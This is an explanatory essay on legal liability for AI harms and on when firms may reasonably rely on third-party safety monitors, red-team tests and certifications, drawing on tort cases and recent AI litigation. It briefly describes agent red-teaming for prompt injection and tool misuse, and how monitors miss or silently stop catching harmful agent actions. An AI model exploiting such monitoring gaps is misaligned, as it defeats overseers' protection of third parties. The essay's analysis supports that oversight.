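# Reasonable reliance on automated safety tools and who is liable when AI causes harm

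## The parties to an AI accident and the basic rules of liability

When an AI system injures someone or damages their property, the victim's claim for compensation usually falls under tort law, the body of rules on wrongful harm. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) gives its purposes as compensating injured people, deterring harmful conduct and sometimes punishing it. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and judges rather than legislatures developed many of its principles.

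Companies that run AI systems increasingly pay other companies to make accidents less likely. They buy software that monitors the AI, tests that probe it for weaknesses, or certification that it meets a standard. If the AI harms someone anyway, a court has to decide whether the company had good reason to trust what it bought, and whether the seller owes the injured person anything.

Very few disputes over AI accidents have reached the courts, so lawyers work largely from older cases about products such as car wheels and power tools. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that explains how English law applies to new technology, published a statement on AI harms in July 2026. *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* (Whittaker, 2026) summarises the statement as expressing confidence in existing law. American lawyers have no equivalent yet. The American Law Institute's *Principles of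 the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* was still a draft in June 2026, when its advisers were due to discuss it.

### The parties

Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little human help, and the agent harms a stranger. The company is the *user firm* (AI statutes often call it the "deployer"), and the stranger is the *victim*, who may never have heard of the user firm before the accident.

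The user firm's suppliers include tool makers and certifiers. A *tool maker* designs and sells automated safety tools. The most important of these here is the *AI safety monitor*, software that checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and flags or blocks those it classifies as harmful. A *third-party monitor* is one supplied by a company other than the one using it. A *certifier* inspects, tests or audits a product or firm and issues a report or certificate that other people rely on.

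The developer of the underlying AI model is usually another, separate company. It trains a general-purpose model and sells access to thousands of customers, and it may know nothing about the task that went wrong. According to Whittaker's summary of the British statement, a careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, while the developer of a general-purpose model is in most circumstances unlikely to be liable for uses it could not foresee. American courts have said little about developers' liability, and van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, found little if any case law on companies that develop such models.

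Real supply chains include more parties, such as data providers and hosting companies, and one company can fill several roles. A model developer that runs its own agent on its own model, with a monitor it wrote, is also the user firm and the tool maker.

A victim cannot sue the AI system itself, because English law does not treat AI as a legal person. No one can be vicariously liable for it either, in the way an employer is liable for an employee who causes a crash while driving on company business. An employer can still be liable when an employee misuses AI at work. The victim must always trace the harm to a person or company.

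### Three kinds of safety service

A monitor or filter runs continuously and checks each action the agent proposes, such as sending a payment or deleting a file, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a human. It can mistakenly allow a harmful action or block a harmless one. Somebody has to choose how strict the monitor is, and a stricter setting generally means fewer misses but more false alarms.

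A test or audit happens over a fixed period and ends in a report. One current example is the assessment for AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. Sigman (2026), who leads AI assessments at the firm Schellman, describes the process in *What is AIUC-1?*. The assessors first look for gaps in the client's policies and technical safeguards, which the client then fixes. Next, they test the agent with realistic attacks to check, among other things, whether it leaks data, misuses its tools or obeys malicious instructions hidden in its input. They then audit the evidence. The process takes most organisations four to eight weeks.

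One firm may test an AI agent while another audits the company that runs it. BSI, a British certification company, carries out the "operational controls" audit for AIUC-1, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* page. The audit covers a client's governance, policies and processes.

A certificate of conformity is a short public statement that a product or firm met the requirements of a named standard. Customers and insurers can rely on it without reading the underlying evidence. The European Union's AI Act puts this idea into law. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines "conformity assessment" as the process of demonstrating that a high-risk AI system fulfils the Act's requirements. The Act uses the term "substantial modification" for certain later changes that the original assessment did not foresee and that affect whether the system still complies.

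That second definition addresses the problem that a certificate can become outdated. A firm using a monitor trusts it to catch the next harmful action, while one relying on a certificate trusts that what the auditors saw in March is still true in November, when the agent may be running on a new model with new tools. Sigman similarly argues that a static risk assessment is not enough for agents in general, because their behaviour can shift with context and the tools available to them.

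The services also overlap. AIUC-1 covers how a firm monitors its agents in production, so a certifier may vouch for a firm's use of a monitor that another company built.

### Negligence

Most claims after an accident are for negligence, which means liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The victim has to prove four things, which in an American civil case means showing that each is more likely true than not.

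- **Duty.** The defendant owed the victim a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm them.
- **Breach.** The defendant did not take that care.
- **Causation.** The harm would not have happened but for the breach, and the link between them was not too remote. Courts usually treat a harm as too remote if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it.
- **Damage.** The victim suffered a kind of harm that the law recognises.

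An American case from 1916 has all four, and its facts resemble a modern software supply chain. Buick sold a car to a dealer, who resold it to Donald MacPherson. A wheel made of defective wood crumbled while he was in the car, and the collapse threw him out and injured him. Buick had bought the wheel from a reputable supplier, which according to the dissenting judge had already delivered 80,000 wheels without a known case of defective wood.

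Damage and causation were clear. On breach, there was evidence that Buick had not inspected the product and that a reasonable inspection could have found the defect. The main dispute was over duty, because Buick said it owed care only to its own buyer, the dealer. Writing for New York's highest court in *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, Cardozo (1916) rejected this argument, remarking that the dealer was the one person almost certain not to use the car. He held that a manufacturer owes a duty of care if it knows that its product will probably be dangerous when badly made and that people other than the buyer will use it without testing it again. He added that buying the wheels from a reputable maker did not excuse Buick from doing ordinary and simple tests.

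If the car in MacPherson v. Buick were an AI agent, Buick would roughly resemble the user firm, and the wheel company would be its supplier of a safety-critical part. Cardozo expressly left open whether the wheel company also owed MacPherson a duty.

Duty is less of an obstacle today. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, writes that defendants in most negligence cases do not contest duty, because modern courts tend to recognise a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others. Several exceptions matter for companies that sell safety services. For instance, courts have often held that a person has no duty to stop somebody else from doing harm.

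The damage requirement also rules out claims over risky conduct that harms nobody. A driver who runs a red light and hits nothing may get a ticket, but is not liable in negligence. Courts are also much more willing to compensate bodily injury and property damage than purely financial loss, such as lost profits without any physical harm. According to Choi, this is because such losses are hard to measure and could expose a defendant to unlimited claims. An AI agent that works with money and documents will often cause this kind of loss.

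### Strict liability for products

Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless. The best-known form covers defective products. In the United States, a plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant was a commercial seller of the product, that the product was defective when sold, and that the defect caused an injury.

In the classic case, William Greenman's wife gave him a Christmas present of a Shopsmith, a power tool that combined a saw, drill and lathe. He was turning a large piece of wood on it when the wood flew out and struck him on the forehead. His experts blamed inadequate screws, which let the machine work loose under normal vibration. The jury awarded him $65,000 against the manufacturer, which appealed, arguing that he had given notice too late under the law of sales.

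Writing for California's Supreme Court in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc.*, Traynor (1963) held that the notice rule was irrelevant. A manufacturer is strictly liable when it puts a product on the market knowing that people will use it without inspecting it for defects, and a defect then injures someone. Traynor reasoned that the companies that sell defective products should bear the cost of injuries, not the injured people, who are "powerless to protect themselves".

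In a negligence claim, the court examines the company's conduct, including what it knew and what it tested, and compares it with what a careful company would have done. In a strict product liability claim, the court examines the product instead. Someone hurt by a product that was not defective has no strict liability claim.

The contrast is also less sharp in practice than in the textbooks. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe American product liability as a mix of standards, some strict and some close to negligence, with large differences between states. Anyone hurt by an AI system faces a further difficulty, because software may not count as a "product" at all. They report that the most common answer in the few American cases seems to be that it does not unless it is part of a physical object. In English law, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 probably does not cover pure software either,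 according to Whittaker, though the Law Commission, the official law-reform body, plans to review the Act.

### Contracts and outsiders

The companies in an AI supply chain have contracts with one another that can allocate liability among them. A tool maker might promise a certain level of performance and cap its liability at a year's fees. A user firm might agree to cover the tool maker's losses if somebody sues. According to Whittaker's summary, contract will generally be the main basis for allocating liability among these companies, and AI poses no special difficulty for it.

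The victim of an AI accident did not sign the contracts among the other parties and is not bound by them. The U.S. Supreme Court stated the principle in *EEOC v. Waffle House, Inc.* (2002): "It goes without saying that a contract cannot bind a nonparty." A restaurant worker had agreed to take any dispute with his employer to private arbitration, but his agreement did not limit what a federal agency could seek for him in court, because the agency had never agreed to arbitrate. The case concerned arbitration, not accidents, but the principle is general.

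A cap on the tool maker's liability therefore limits how much the user firm can recover from the tool maker. It does not usually reduce what an injured outsider can claim from either of them, because the duty to take care comes from the general law, not their agreement. If the tool maker promised its customer that the monitor would work, the outsider usually can't sue on that promise and needs a claim in tort. A victim who is also a customer and has accepted terms of service may be able to claim less, because a contract can sometimes limit the duty of care between its parties.

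### An example with numbers

Suppose a firm runs an AI agent on 1,000,000 tasks a year. Without any checks, 100 of those tasks would each cause $50,000 of harm to an outsider, for a total of $5 million. That is one accident in 10,000 tasks, so a person watching the agent for an afternoon would probably see nothing wrong.

The firm buys a third-party monitor that the vendor says catches 90% of harmful actions. If that is right, the monitor stops 90 of the 100 accidents, and the other ten still cost outsiders $500,000 a year.

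The firm's loss depends heavily on the 90% figure. With these numbers, each percentage point changes the yearly total by one accident, or $50,000. If the monitor catches only 70% of harmful actions in this firm's line of work, 30 accidents get through and the loss is $1.5 million. The firm may not find out for some time, because a missed action produces no alert.

Suppose one of the ten victims sues. The first issue is whether buying the monitor was enough, or whether a careful firm would have tested the vendor's figure or paid for a second check on the riskiest tasks. The answer depends partly on what the extra precautions would have cost compared with the harm they would have prevented. The second issue is whether the vendor owes the victim anything, given that the two never dealt with each other and the vendor had said the monitor would miss one harmful action in ten. The same question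 arises for any certifier that approved the whole arrangement. The last issue is who pays, and in what shares if more than one company was at fault. If every company took reasonable care and no rule of strict liability applies, the ten victims bear the $500,000 themselves.

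## When trusting a safety tool counts as reasonable care

When one of the ten victims in the example sues, the firm will probably reply that it paid specialists to prevent such accidents and had good reason to trust them. Lawyers call this *reasonable reliance*, which means trusting another's work as a careful person would have in the same circumstances.

### Three legal uses of reliance

Sometimes the person who relied is the one suing. An investor might read a careless audit report, lend the company money, and lose it. To recover the loss from the auditor, the investor usually has to show that they reasonably relied on the report. The victim of an AI accident can rarely make this claim, because they never saw the monitor's specifications or the firm's certificate.

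In a negligence case, reliance usually helps the defendant. A firm that uses AI can cite its safety monitor as evidence that it took care, and the judge or jury weighs this with the other evidence. Buick argued in MacPherson v. Buick that it had relied on its wheel supplier, and lost.

Legislatures have also made reliance a complete defence to some claims. A defendant who proves the conditions in the statute is not liable, even if a jury might have wanted more care. These statutes often change the burden of proof too, and some require the defendant to prove that its trust was reasonable.

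Few statutes of this kind would cover an AI accident, so a user firm will mostly have to offer its reliance on a safety tool as evidence that it took care. The court must then decide how much care was enough.

### Weighing the cost of another check

The best-known formula for reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a Second Circuit case about a sunken barge. In January 1944, the *Anna C* was moored at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour. Two men from a tug readjusted its mooring lines, which then gave way, and the barge drifted into a tanker whose propeller broke a hole in the barge's hull. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had left the previous afternoon and nobody was aboard to notice the leak.

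The barge's owner wanted compensation, so the court had to decide whether leaving her unattended was careless. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Leaving out the precaution is careless if

B < P × L

He held that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, because tugs were constantly moving barges around the crowded wartime harbour. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

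Hand gave no figures in the barge case, and courts seldom have them, but the running example does. For a firm that handles many tasks, P × L is the yearly loss a precaution would be expected to prevent. Suppose the firm could spend $200,000 a year on a second check that works independently of the monitor and catches 6 of the 10 remaining accidents. The check would prevent $300,000 in losses, which is more than it costs, so leaving it out is careless.

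Now suppose the second check costs the same but uses the same model as the monitor, so it tends to miss the same things. It catches only 2 of the 10 accidents, which saves $100,000. That is less than the check costs, so the test does not require buying it. At this price, a check has to catch more than 4 of the 10 to be worth buying.

The monitor and the overlapping check together prevent 92 accidents a year, a benefit worth $4.6 million. The monitor alone prevents 90, so the second check should be credited with only two.

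The answer also depends on whether the vendor's 90% figure is accurate. If the true figure is 70%, 30 accidents remain. An overlapping check that catches a fifth of them would prevent six, so the firm should buy it.

| Second check | Yearly cost (B) | Accidents prevented | Loss avoided (P × L) | Careless to leave out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, monitor catches 90% | $200,000 | 6 of 10 | $300,000 | Yes |
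| Overlapping, monitor catches 90% | $200,000 | 2 of 10 | $100,000 | No |
| Overlapping, monitor catches 70% | $200,000 | 6 of 30 | $300,000 | Yes |

A firm that has never tested the vendor's figure on its own tasks can't tell which row it is in.

A human reviewer may not be an independent check on a safety tool, because people tend to trust automated decisions too much, even when they can see evidence against them. Htin calls this tendency automation bias in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* and applies Hand's formula to it. A reviewer who sees the monitor's "safe" verdict first will often agree with it, and then the review misses the same problems the monitor missed. One remedy is to make reviewers commit to a view before they see the verdict. Htin's example is a judge who has to enter their reasoning before seeing an algorithm's risk score.

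Htin also argues that the burden of checking an AI system can be impossible to define. If a hospital buys a tool because it detects tumours that doctors can't see, a doctor can't verify its results by looking, and the burden "effectively approaches infinity". This is a good objection to requiring doctors to confirm every result by eye, but a weaker objection to requiring other precautions. For example, the hospital could compare a sample of the tool's results with later biopsies at an ordinary cost.

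### Industry custom and published standards

The firm might also argue that nobody else in its industry runs a second check. Hand had dealt with a similar argument fifteen years before the barge case. In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York, and each lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey. Four other tows had taken shelter after a mild warning that morning. A stronger warning went out by radio in the evening, but the two tugs missed it because their radios were broken. The radios belonged to the tugs' masters, and the tugs' owner had neither supplied nor supervised the equipment.

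In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) held tugs responsible for lacking working radios, even though only one towing line supplied them at the time. He wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts must ultimately decide what is required. A suitable radio was inexpensive and reasonably reliable if maintained. The other owners had left the matter to their crews, "so far as they can be said to have relied at all".

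Strictly, the tugs were liable because they were unseaworthy, meaning unfit for the voyage. Hand's famous remark also went further than he needed, since some tugs had radios and others did not, so there was no settled custom to overrule. But the principle has lasted, so common practice is evidence of reasonable care but not proof of it.

Courts treat published standards in much the same way. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, searched the legal database Westlaw and reviewed 107 cases in which courts discussed industry standards in a relevant way. They organised the cases around seven questions:

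- What kind of claim was it (negligence or product liability, for example)?
- What was the standard supposed to prove?
- Who wrote it?
- Did it apply to this defendant and this risk?
- Did it exist at the time?
- Had an expert witness applied it properly?
- Did a statute give it extra force?

They found that compliance with a standard is "almost never conclusive", and that breaking one is rarely enough on its own to make a defendant liable. In one case, a federal court in Georgia let the jury consider international safety standards, but only as one factor among several. In strict liability cases about product design, Pennsylvania's courts exclude evidence of compliance altogether, because it draws attention away from the product and towards the manufacturer's conduct. The main exceptions are statutes that give compliance a stronger effect.

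Hurwitz and Lu disclose that an AI model did part of this research. After a manual review, they gave the case summaries and an outline to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which looked for further patterns and wrote a first draft of the survey for revision. In one prompt, they told the model that at least one citation was wrong and asked it to find an example. A footnote elsewhere in the article attributes a phrase about "collective and cumulative learning" to *The T.J. Hooper*, but the phrase is not in the opinion. Hurwitz and Lu also warn that their sample is not comprehensive. The survey is therefore better evidence of the general pattern, which fits the older cases, than of what any one court decided.

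Hurwitz and Lu expect AI standards to carry less weight than older ones. Established engineering standards reflect decades of accidents, whereas organisations are writing AI standards with little experience to draw on. A standard's publication date can also affect how courts use it. One court refused to accept a standard published in 1975 as proof of what the industry knew in 1974, but another accepted a later standard as evidence that a safer design had been feasible. So if a firm is sued over an accident in 2026, the plaintiff might use a monitoring standard from 2027 to show that a second check had been possible.

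### Reliance as a statutory defence

Company directors have unusually strong protection when they rely on others. Under section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law, which governs many large American companies, directors are fully protected if they rely in good faith on company records or on reports from officers, employees and outside experts. For an outside expert, the directors must reasonably believe the subject is within the expert's competence, and the company, or someone acting for it, must have chosen the expert with reasonable care. This protects directors from claims that they failed in their duties to the company, but it does not protect the company from claims by a stranger injured by its AI agent.

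Directors also need a way to receive safety reports. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court considered a claim against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The shareholder who sued alleged that the board had no food safety committee, no regular schedule for discussing the subject and no procedure requiring managers to pass on warnings. The directors replied that the company followed food safety regulations and that government inspectors visited its plants.

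The court let the case go ahead because following the regulations did not show that the directors had tried in good faith to set up their own system for monitoring the company's most important risk. The court was ruling only on allegations, and the shareholder still had to prove bad faith, which is much harder to prove than carelessness. But a company whose whole business is one AI agent looks similar to a company that only makes ice cream. Its directors would be unwise to rely on a vendor's certificate if they had no regular way of hearing about the accidents the monitor missed.

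Section 11 of the US Securities Act contains a more detailed reliance defence. A company that sells bonds or shares to the public has to file a registration statement describing its finances. If the statement contains an important falsehood, investors can sue the underwriters, the banks that bring the securities to market, without showing that they relied on it. The underwriters then have to prove a defence, and what they must prove depends on the part of the document:

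- **Ordinary parts.** The underwriters must have made a reasonable investigation, and must have had reasonable grounds to believe that the statements were true.
- **"Expertised" parts.** These rest on the authority of an expert, as audited accounts do. The underwriters must have had no reasonable ground to believe that the statements were untrue, and must not have believed it. They do not have to investigate unless something gives them reason to.

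The company that issues the securities can use neither defence.

Managers at WorldCom, a telecoms company that went bankrupt in 2002, disguised billions of dollars of running costs as investments. The banks that underwrote its bonds in 2000 and 2001 said they were entitled to trust its auditor, Arthur Andersen. *In Re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation* (Cote, 2004) held that reliance on audited accounts "may not be blind". The audit is no longer enough if a *red flag* appears, meaning a warning sign that would lead a careful person to stop trusting the audit and check for themselves.

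One possible red flag was that WorldCom reported spending a much smaller share of its revenue on line costs, its largest operating expense, than AT&T and Sprint did. The banks replied that the figures were public and that nobody else had announced a suspicion of fraud. Cote answered that the banks still had to apply their own expertise, and that a jury could decide the gap called for an investigation. She rejected another suggested red flag, the chief executive's heavy borrowing against his WorldCom shares. He badly needed the share price to stay up, but the banks had no reason to think he would commit fraud. She did not decide whether the banks were liable, and left the disputed red flags for trial.

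The banks also relied on "comfort letters", in which Andersen described its more limited review of WorldCom's unaudited quarterly accounts. Cote held that these letters did not make the accounts "expertised", so the banks had to show they had made their own reasonable investigation.

### Six conditions for reasonable reliance

These rulings come from different areas of law and are not an official checklist. Together, they suggest that a firm's trust in a safety tool is reasonable if the tool's supplier is competent and the firm chose the tool carefully, uses it within its scope, gives it the information it needs, sees no warning signs and keeps checking that it works. A firm that meets all six conditions can still be liable, because some duties remain with it even after careful delegation.

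**The supplier has to be competent at the particular task.** Suppose a company with an excellent record in spam filtering sells its first monitor for AI agents. That record is only weak evidence of how well the monitor handles payments or file deletions, so a careful buyer would want test results on those actions before trusting the 90% figure. Buick still had to do simple tests even though its supplier had a long record with the same product Buick was buying.

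**Careful selection.** A firm does not always have to buy the best tool. Suppose a rival monitor catches 88% of harmful actions instead of 90%. In the running example, choosing it would lead to two more accidents a year, or $100,000 of harm. If the better monitor costs $150,000 more, the firm may buy the weaker one under the Hand test. If it costs only $20,000 more, buying the weaker one is careless. In either case, the firm must have compared the two. Buying the tool everyone else uses shows only that the firm followed custom, which does not by itself prove reasonable care.

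**Use within scope.** Andersen's comfort letters did not justify the same trust as its full audits of the same company. Reliance on a monitor has similar limits. A firm might buy one that the vendor tested on English text, and later let its agent answer customers in Spanish. This case is hard when the vendor's documents don't mention other languages. The firm should not assume the monitor works as well in Spanish, because the 90% figure describes only what the vendor tested. It could run its own test in Spanish, or keep a person involved until it has done so.

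**Full information.** When defendants say that they followed a lawyer's advice, American courts generally require them to show that they told the lawyer all the relevant facts. Similarly, relying on a monitor to catch a problem is reasonable only if the monitor gets the information it needs to do so. For example, a privacy rule might prevent a firm from sending customer files to an outside vendor, so the vendor's monitor sees the agent's proposed payment but not the invoice behind it, and can't tell that the invoice is fake. It may be reasonable for the firm to withhold the files, but it then needs another check for fake invoices because it can't reasonably rely on the monitor to catch them.

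A firm cannot reasonably rely on a monitor if it ignores red flags. Good news can be a red flag, as it may have been at WorldCom. Suppose the monitor's alerts fall by half in a month while the agent's workload stays the same. The agent may have improved, or the monitor may have stopped working properly. The firm does not have to assume the worst, but it should find out which happened. Cote describes an earlier case, *Software Toolworks*, in which underwriters found a memo suggesting that the company had backdated a contract. They demanded an explanation from the auditor, obtained written confirmation of particular contracts and consulted other accounting firms. The appeal court held that this was reasonable, but said they would have lost the right to rely on the audit if they had done nothing. A vendor's wish to sell its product is not a red flag by itself, just as the debts of WorldCom's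 chief executive were not.

**Continued checking.** The barge *Anna C* broke loose after her attendant, or bargee, had been away for 21 hours. The Second Circuit held that tying up a barge properly does not always excuse leaving her unattended. But it also accepted that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", so the owner did not need to keep someone aboard at all times.

The same problem arises when a vendor updates a monitor every week. A full retest after each update might cost $10,000, or $520,000 a year. Suppose that one update a year breaks the monitor completely, and that without retesting the firm takes a month to notice. In that month, 7.5 accidents happen that the monitor would normally have stopped, costing $375,000. The Hand test does not require the full retest every week, because the retests would cost more than the accidents they prevent. But suppose the firm could detect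 the failure immediately by running a small set of known harmful actions through the monitor after each update. At $2,000 a time, this would cost $104,000 a year, so skipping it would be careless.

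## Duties a firm keeps after hiring an expert

A firm that chooses its monitor carefully and checks it sensibly may still have to pay for the vendor's mistakes. Whether it must depends on older law about hiring others to do skilled or dangerous work.

### The independent-contractor rule

An employer can be vicariously liable for an employee's carelessness even if the employer did nothing wrong. An independent contractor runs a separate business and decides how to do the job. In both England and the United States, a client who chose the contractor carefully is ordinarily not liable for the contractor's negligence. If a plumber with a good record floods the flat below, the neighbour has to sue the plumber. The usual justification is that the contractor controls the work, so it is better placed to prevent accidents, insure against them and include the cost in its price.

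Whether a worker is an employee or a contractor therefore depends mainly on control. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, quotes the American Law Institute's definition of an employee as someone whose employer has the right to control the "manner and means" of the work, even if the employer rarely uses that right. The legal term *agent*, which is much older than "AI agent", is broader and covers anyone who agrees to act on another's behalf and subject to their control. Chang notes that some courts require much less control for someone to count as an agent than as an employee.

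A monitor vendor that writes its own code and serves hundreds of customers would normally be an independent contractor. The user firm may choose how strict the monitor is, but it doesn't tell the vendor's engineers how to build it.

A client is always liable for its own carelessness, such as hiring someone unqualified. The exceptions to the contractor rule also make a client liable for the contractor's carelessness, even when the client is blameless. The American Law Institute's 1965 summary of tort law lists these exceptions in fourteen sections.

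Some exceptions cover inherently dangerous work. In *Honeywill and Stein v Larkin Brothers* (1934), a company hired photographers to take pictures inside a cinema. Their flash used burning magnesium powder, which set fire to the curtains, and England's Court of Appeal held the company liable for the photographers' negligence. English courts have since limited this rule to exceptionally dangerous activities. American courts apply it more widely, but generally only if the work's special danger causes the accident. A client who hires a demolition crew may be liable for a badly planned explosion, but not for a crash on the crew's drive home.

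Other exceptions depend on the duty. The holder of a *non-delegable duty* stays liable even after hiring a competent contractor to perform it. The name is slightly misleading, because the holder can still delegate the work.

### A lift, a step and a set of brakes

In *Haseldine v Daw* (1941), a man visiting a block of flats was injured when its hydraulic lift fell. The landlord had hired specialist engineers to maintain the lift, and one of their workers had repaired it carelessly. The Court of Appeal held that the landlord was not liable. He knew nothing about hydraulics, so taking care meant finding competent engineers and following their advice. The visitor could still claim against the engineers, who also owed him a duty of care.

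Four years later, the same court decided *Woodward v Mayor of Hastings* (1945). A pupil slipped on a school step that a cleaner had left icy after brushing away the snow. The defendants denied responsibility for the cleaner's negligence, but the court held them liable whether or not she was their employee. Lord Justice du Parcq found "no esoteric quality" in cleaning a snowy step. The people in charge of the school did not need an expert to know that it was slippery.

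In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), Rath's brakes failed and she hit Maloney's car. A mechanic had overhauled the brakes negligently, and Rath had no reason to suspect a problem. The California Supreme Court declined to make drivers strictly liable for brake failures, but it held that a driver's duty to maintain the brakes was non-delegable, so Rath was liable for the mechanic's negligence.

| Case | Did the work need expertise? | Could the client easily check it? | Danger if done badly | Was the client liable? |
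|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Haseldine* | Yes | No | Severe | No |
| *Woodward* | No | Yes | Moderate | Yes |
| *Maloney* | Yes | No | Severe | Yes |

Technical difficulty and the ability to check the work explain the two English decisions, but not why Rath lost and the landlord won. Danger does not explain the difference either, because a falling lift can kill people as easily as a car without brakes.

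One difference is that California had a statute requiring drivers to keep their brakes in good order. Its courts were also readier to make duties non-delegable. In *Brown v. George Pepperdine Foundation* (1943), California's Supreme Court had held that a landlord could not shift responsibility for a dangerous lift to a contractor, even a carefully chosen one. In California, Haseldine would probably have won against his landlord.

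Traynor also reasoned that non-delegable duties reduce the need for strict liability, because they help ensure that an injured person can find a defendant who can pay. He gave this as a reason for the general rule, though, and did not ask whether Rath was richer than her mechanic.

English law now has a more structured test for duties owed to people in someone else's care. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a schoolgirl suffered a serious brain injury in a swimming lesson that a contractor ran for her school. The UK Supreme Court held that the education authority owed her a non-delegable duty. Under Lord Sumption's test, the claimant must be vulnerable, have an existing relationship with the defendant that places her in its care, and have no control over how the defendant performs its duty. The contractor must also have been negligent in the very task that the defendant had taken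 on and delegated to it.

A hospital patient might meet this test if the hospital delegated part of their care to a company running an AI system. If an AI agent leaked a stranger's bank details, the stranger probably would not meet it, because they had no earlier relationship with the user firm. An American plaintiff could try the broader reasoning in *Maloney*, and would have a much stronger case if a statute required the user firm to maintain working safeguards.

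### Firms that blame their software

Some firms have tried to blame the software. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. Its answer, that passengers could claim the discount after booking, was wrong, and the airline refused to pay. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) recounts the airline's argument that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions".

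In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. Air Canada pointed out that another page gave the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was more reliable than another. It awarded Moffatt about C$800.

Schneier sees the Air Canada decision as a potential precedent for a duty of care over chatbots. The precedent is weak because the tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts. Air Canada also gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot, so the tribunal did not decide what happens when a firm proves that it chose an outside supplier carefully.

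A larger case concerned Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. In January 2026, overviews linked two Munich publishers to subscription traps and other scams. Google's AI had mixed them up with unrelated companies, and the first source it cited did not mention the publishers. The publishers complained by letter, email and online form, and Google asked for more information three weeks later.

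On 28 May 2026, Munich's regional court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims in its AI overviews (LG München I, 2026). German courts had usually required a search engine to act only after somebody reported an obvious violation on a linked page. The Munich court treated the overviews differently because they contained new statements that appeared in none of the linked pages. It considered these statements Google's own because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms.

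Google replied that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that users could check, but held that a speaker is usually still liable for a false statement that further research would disprove. It compared the overviews to newspaper front pages. Many people read only the headline, so a newspaper can be liable for a false one even if the article inside corrects it. An overview was also self-contained and carried no warning that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

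Another problem with Google's argument is that only the users could have checked, and the publishers who were harmed could not make them click on a link.

The Google ruling does not settle how German law would treat a firm that relied on a monitor. The publishers sought an injunction, which German law allows without proof of fault. Damages normally require fault, so careful reliance could still matter in a damages claim. Google was also running its own AI, not a contractor's.

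The Munich ruling is also not final. Google said it would appeal, according to Connor's *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (2026). Four days after the ruling, a Berlin court declined to treat AI search summaries as the operator's own commercial communication, reasoning that users understand them as summaries of other people's websites. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) contrasts the two decisions, although the Berlin claims were about trademarks and unfair competition, not reputation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice may soon give guidance, because a court in Hamm has allowed an appeal to it in a related case, according to Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (2026).

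### When the vendor is the client's agent

In the American case *Mobley v. Workday*, the plaintiff unusually sued the software vendor and none of its customers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within the hour. He claims that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

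Workday argued that the discrimination laws did not cover it because it only supplied software, but these laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the main claims proceed on that basis in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She held that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday, and that it made no difference whether a person or a program did the screening. She also wrote that employers "cannot escape liability for discrimination by delegating" functions like hiring, so they can still be sued even if Workday is treated as their agent.

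Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor secretly builds a tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers who use it don't know this, so they have not discriminated intentionally. If the law doesn't cover the vendor, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination.

Chang argues that Workday is an employer's agent rather than an independent contractor. Employers cannot see or direct how its software ranks people, but he thinks they keep enough control because they can audit or override its results, switch features off or end the contract. Customers can switch off or cancel almost any software, however, so Chang also needs to distinguish vendors that take part in a decision from those that merely supply a tool such as a database. The vendor of a monitor that blocks actions by itself seems closer to the first kind. But Mobley's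 theory depends on the words "any agent" in particular statutes, and those words don't apply to an ordinary negligence claim.

*Mobley v. Workday* was still undecided in late 2026. In June, Judge Lin allowed claims under California law to continue. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that under this law an agent is directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customer is liable. In July, Lin refused Workday permission to appeal immediately on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* case page.

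More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up that group and to reject wider class actions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says that employers make the hiring decisions and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated against anyone.

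### Should AI oversight be non-delegable?

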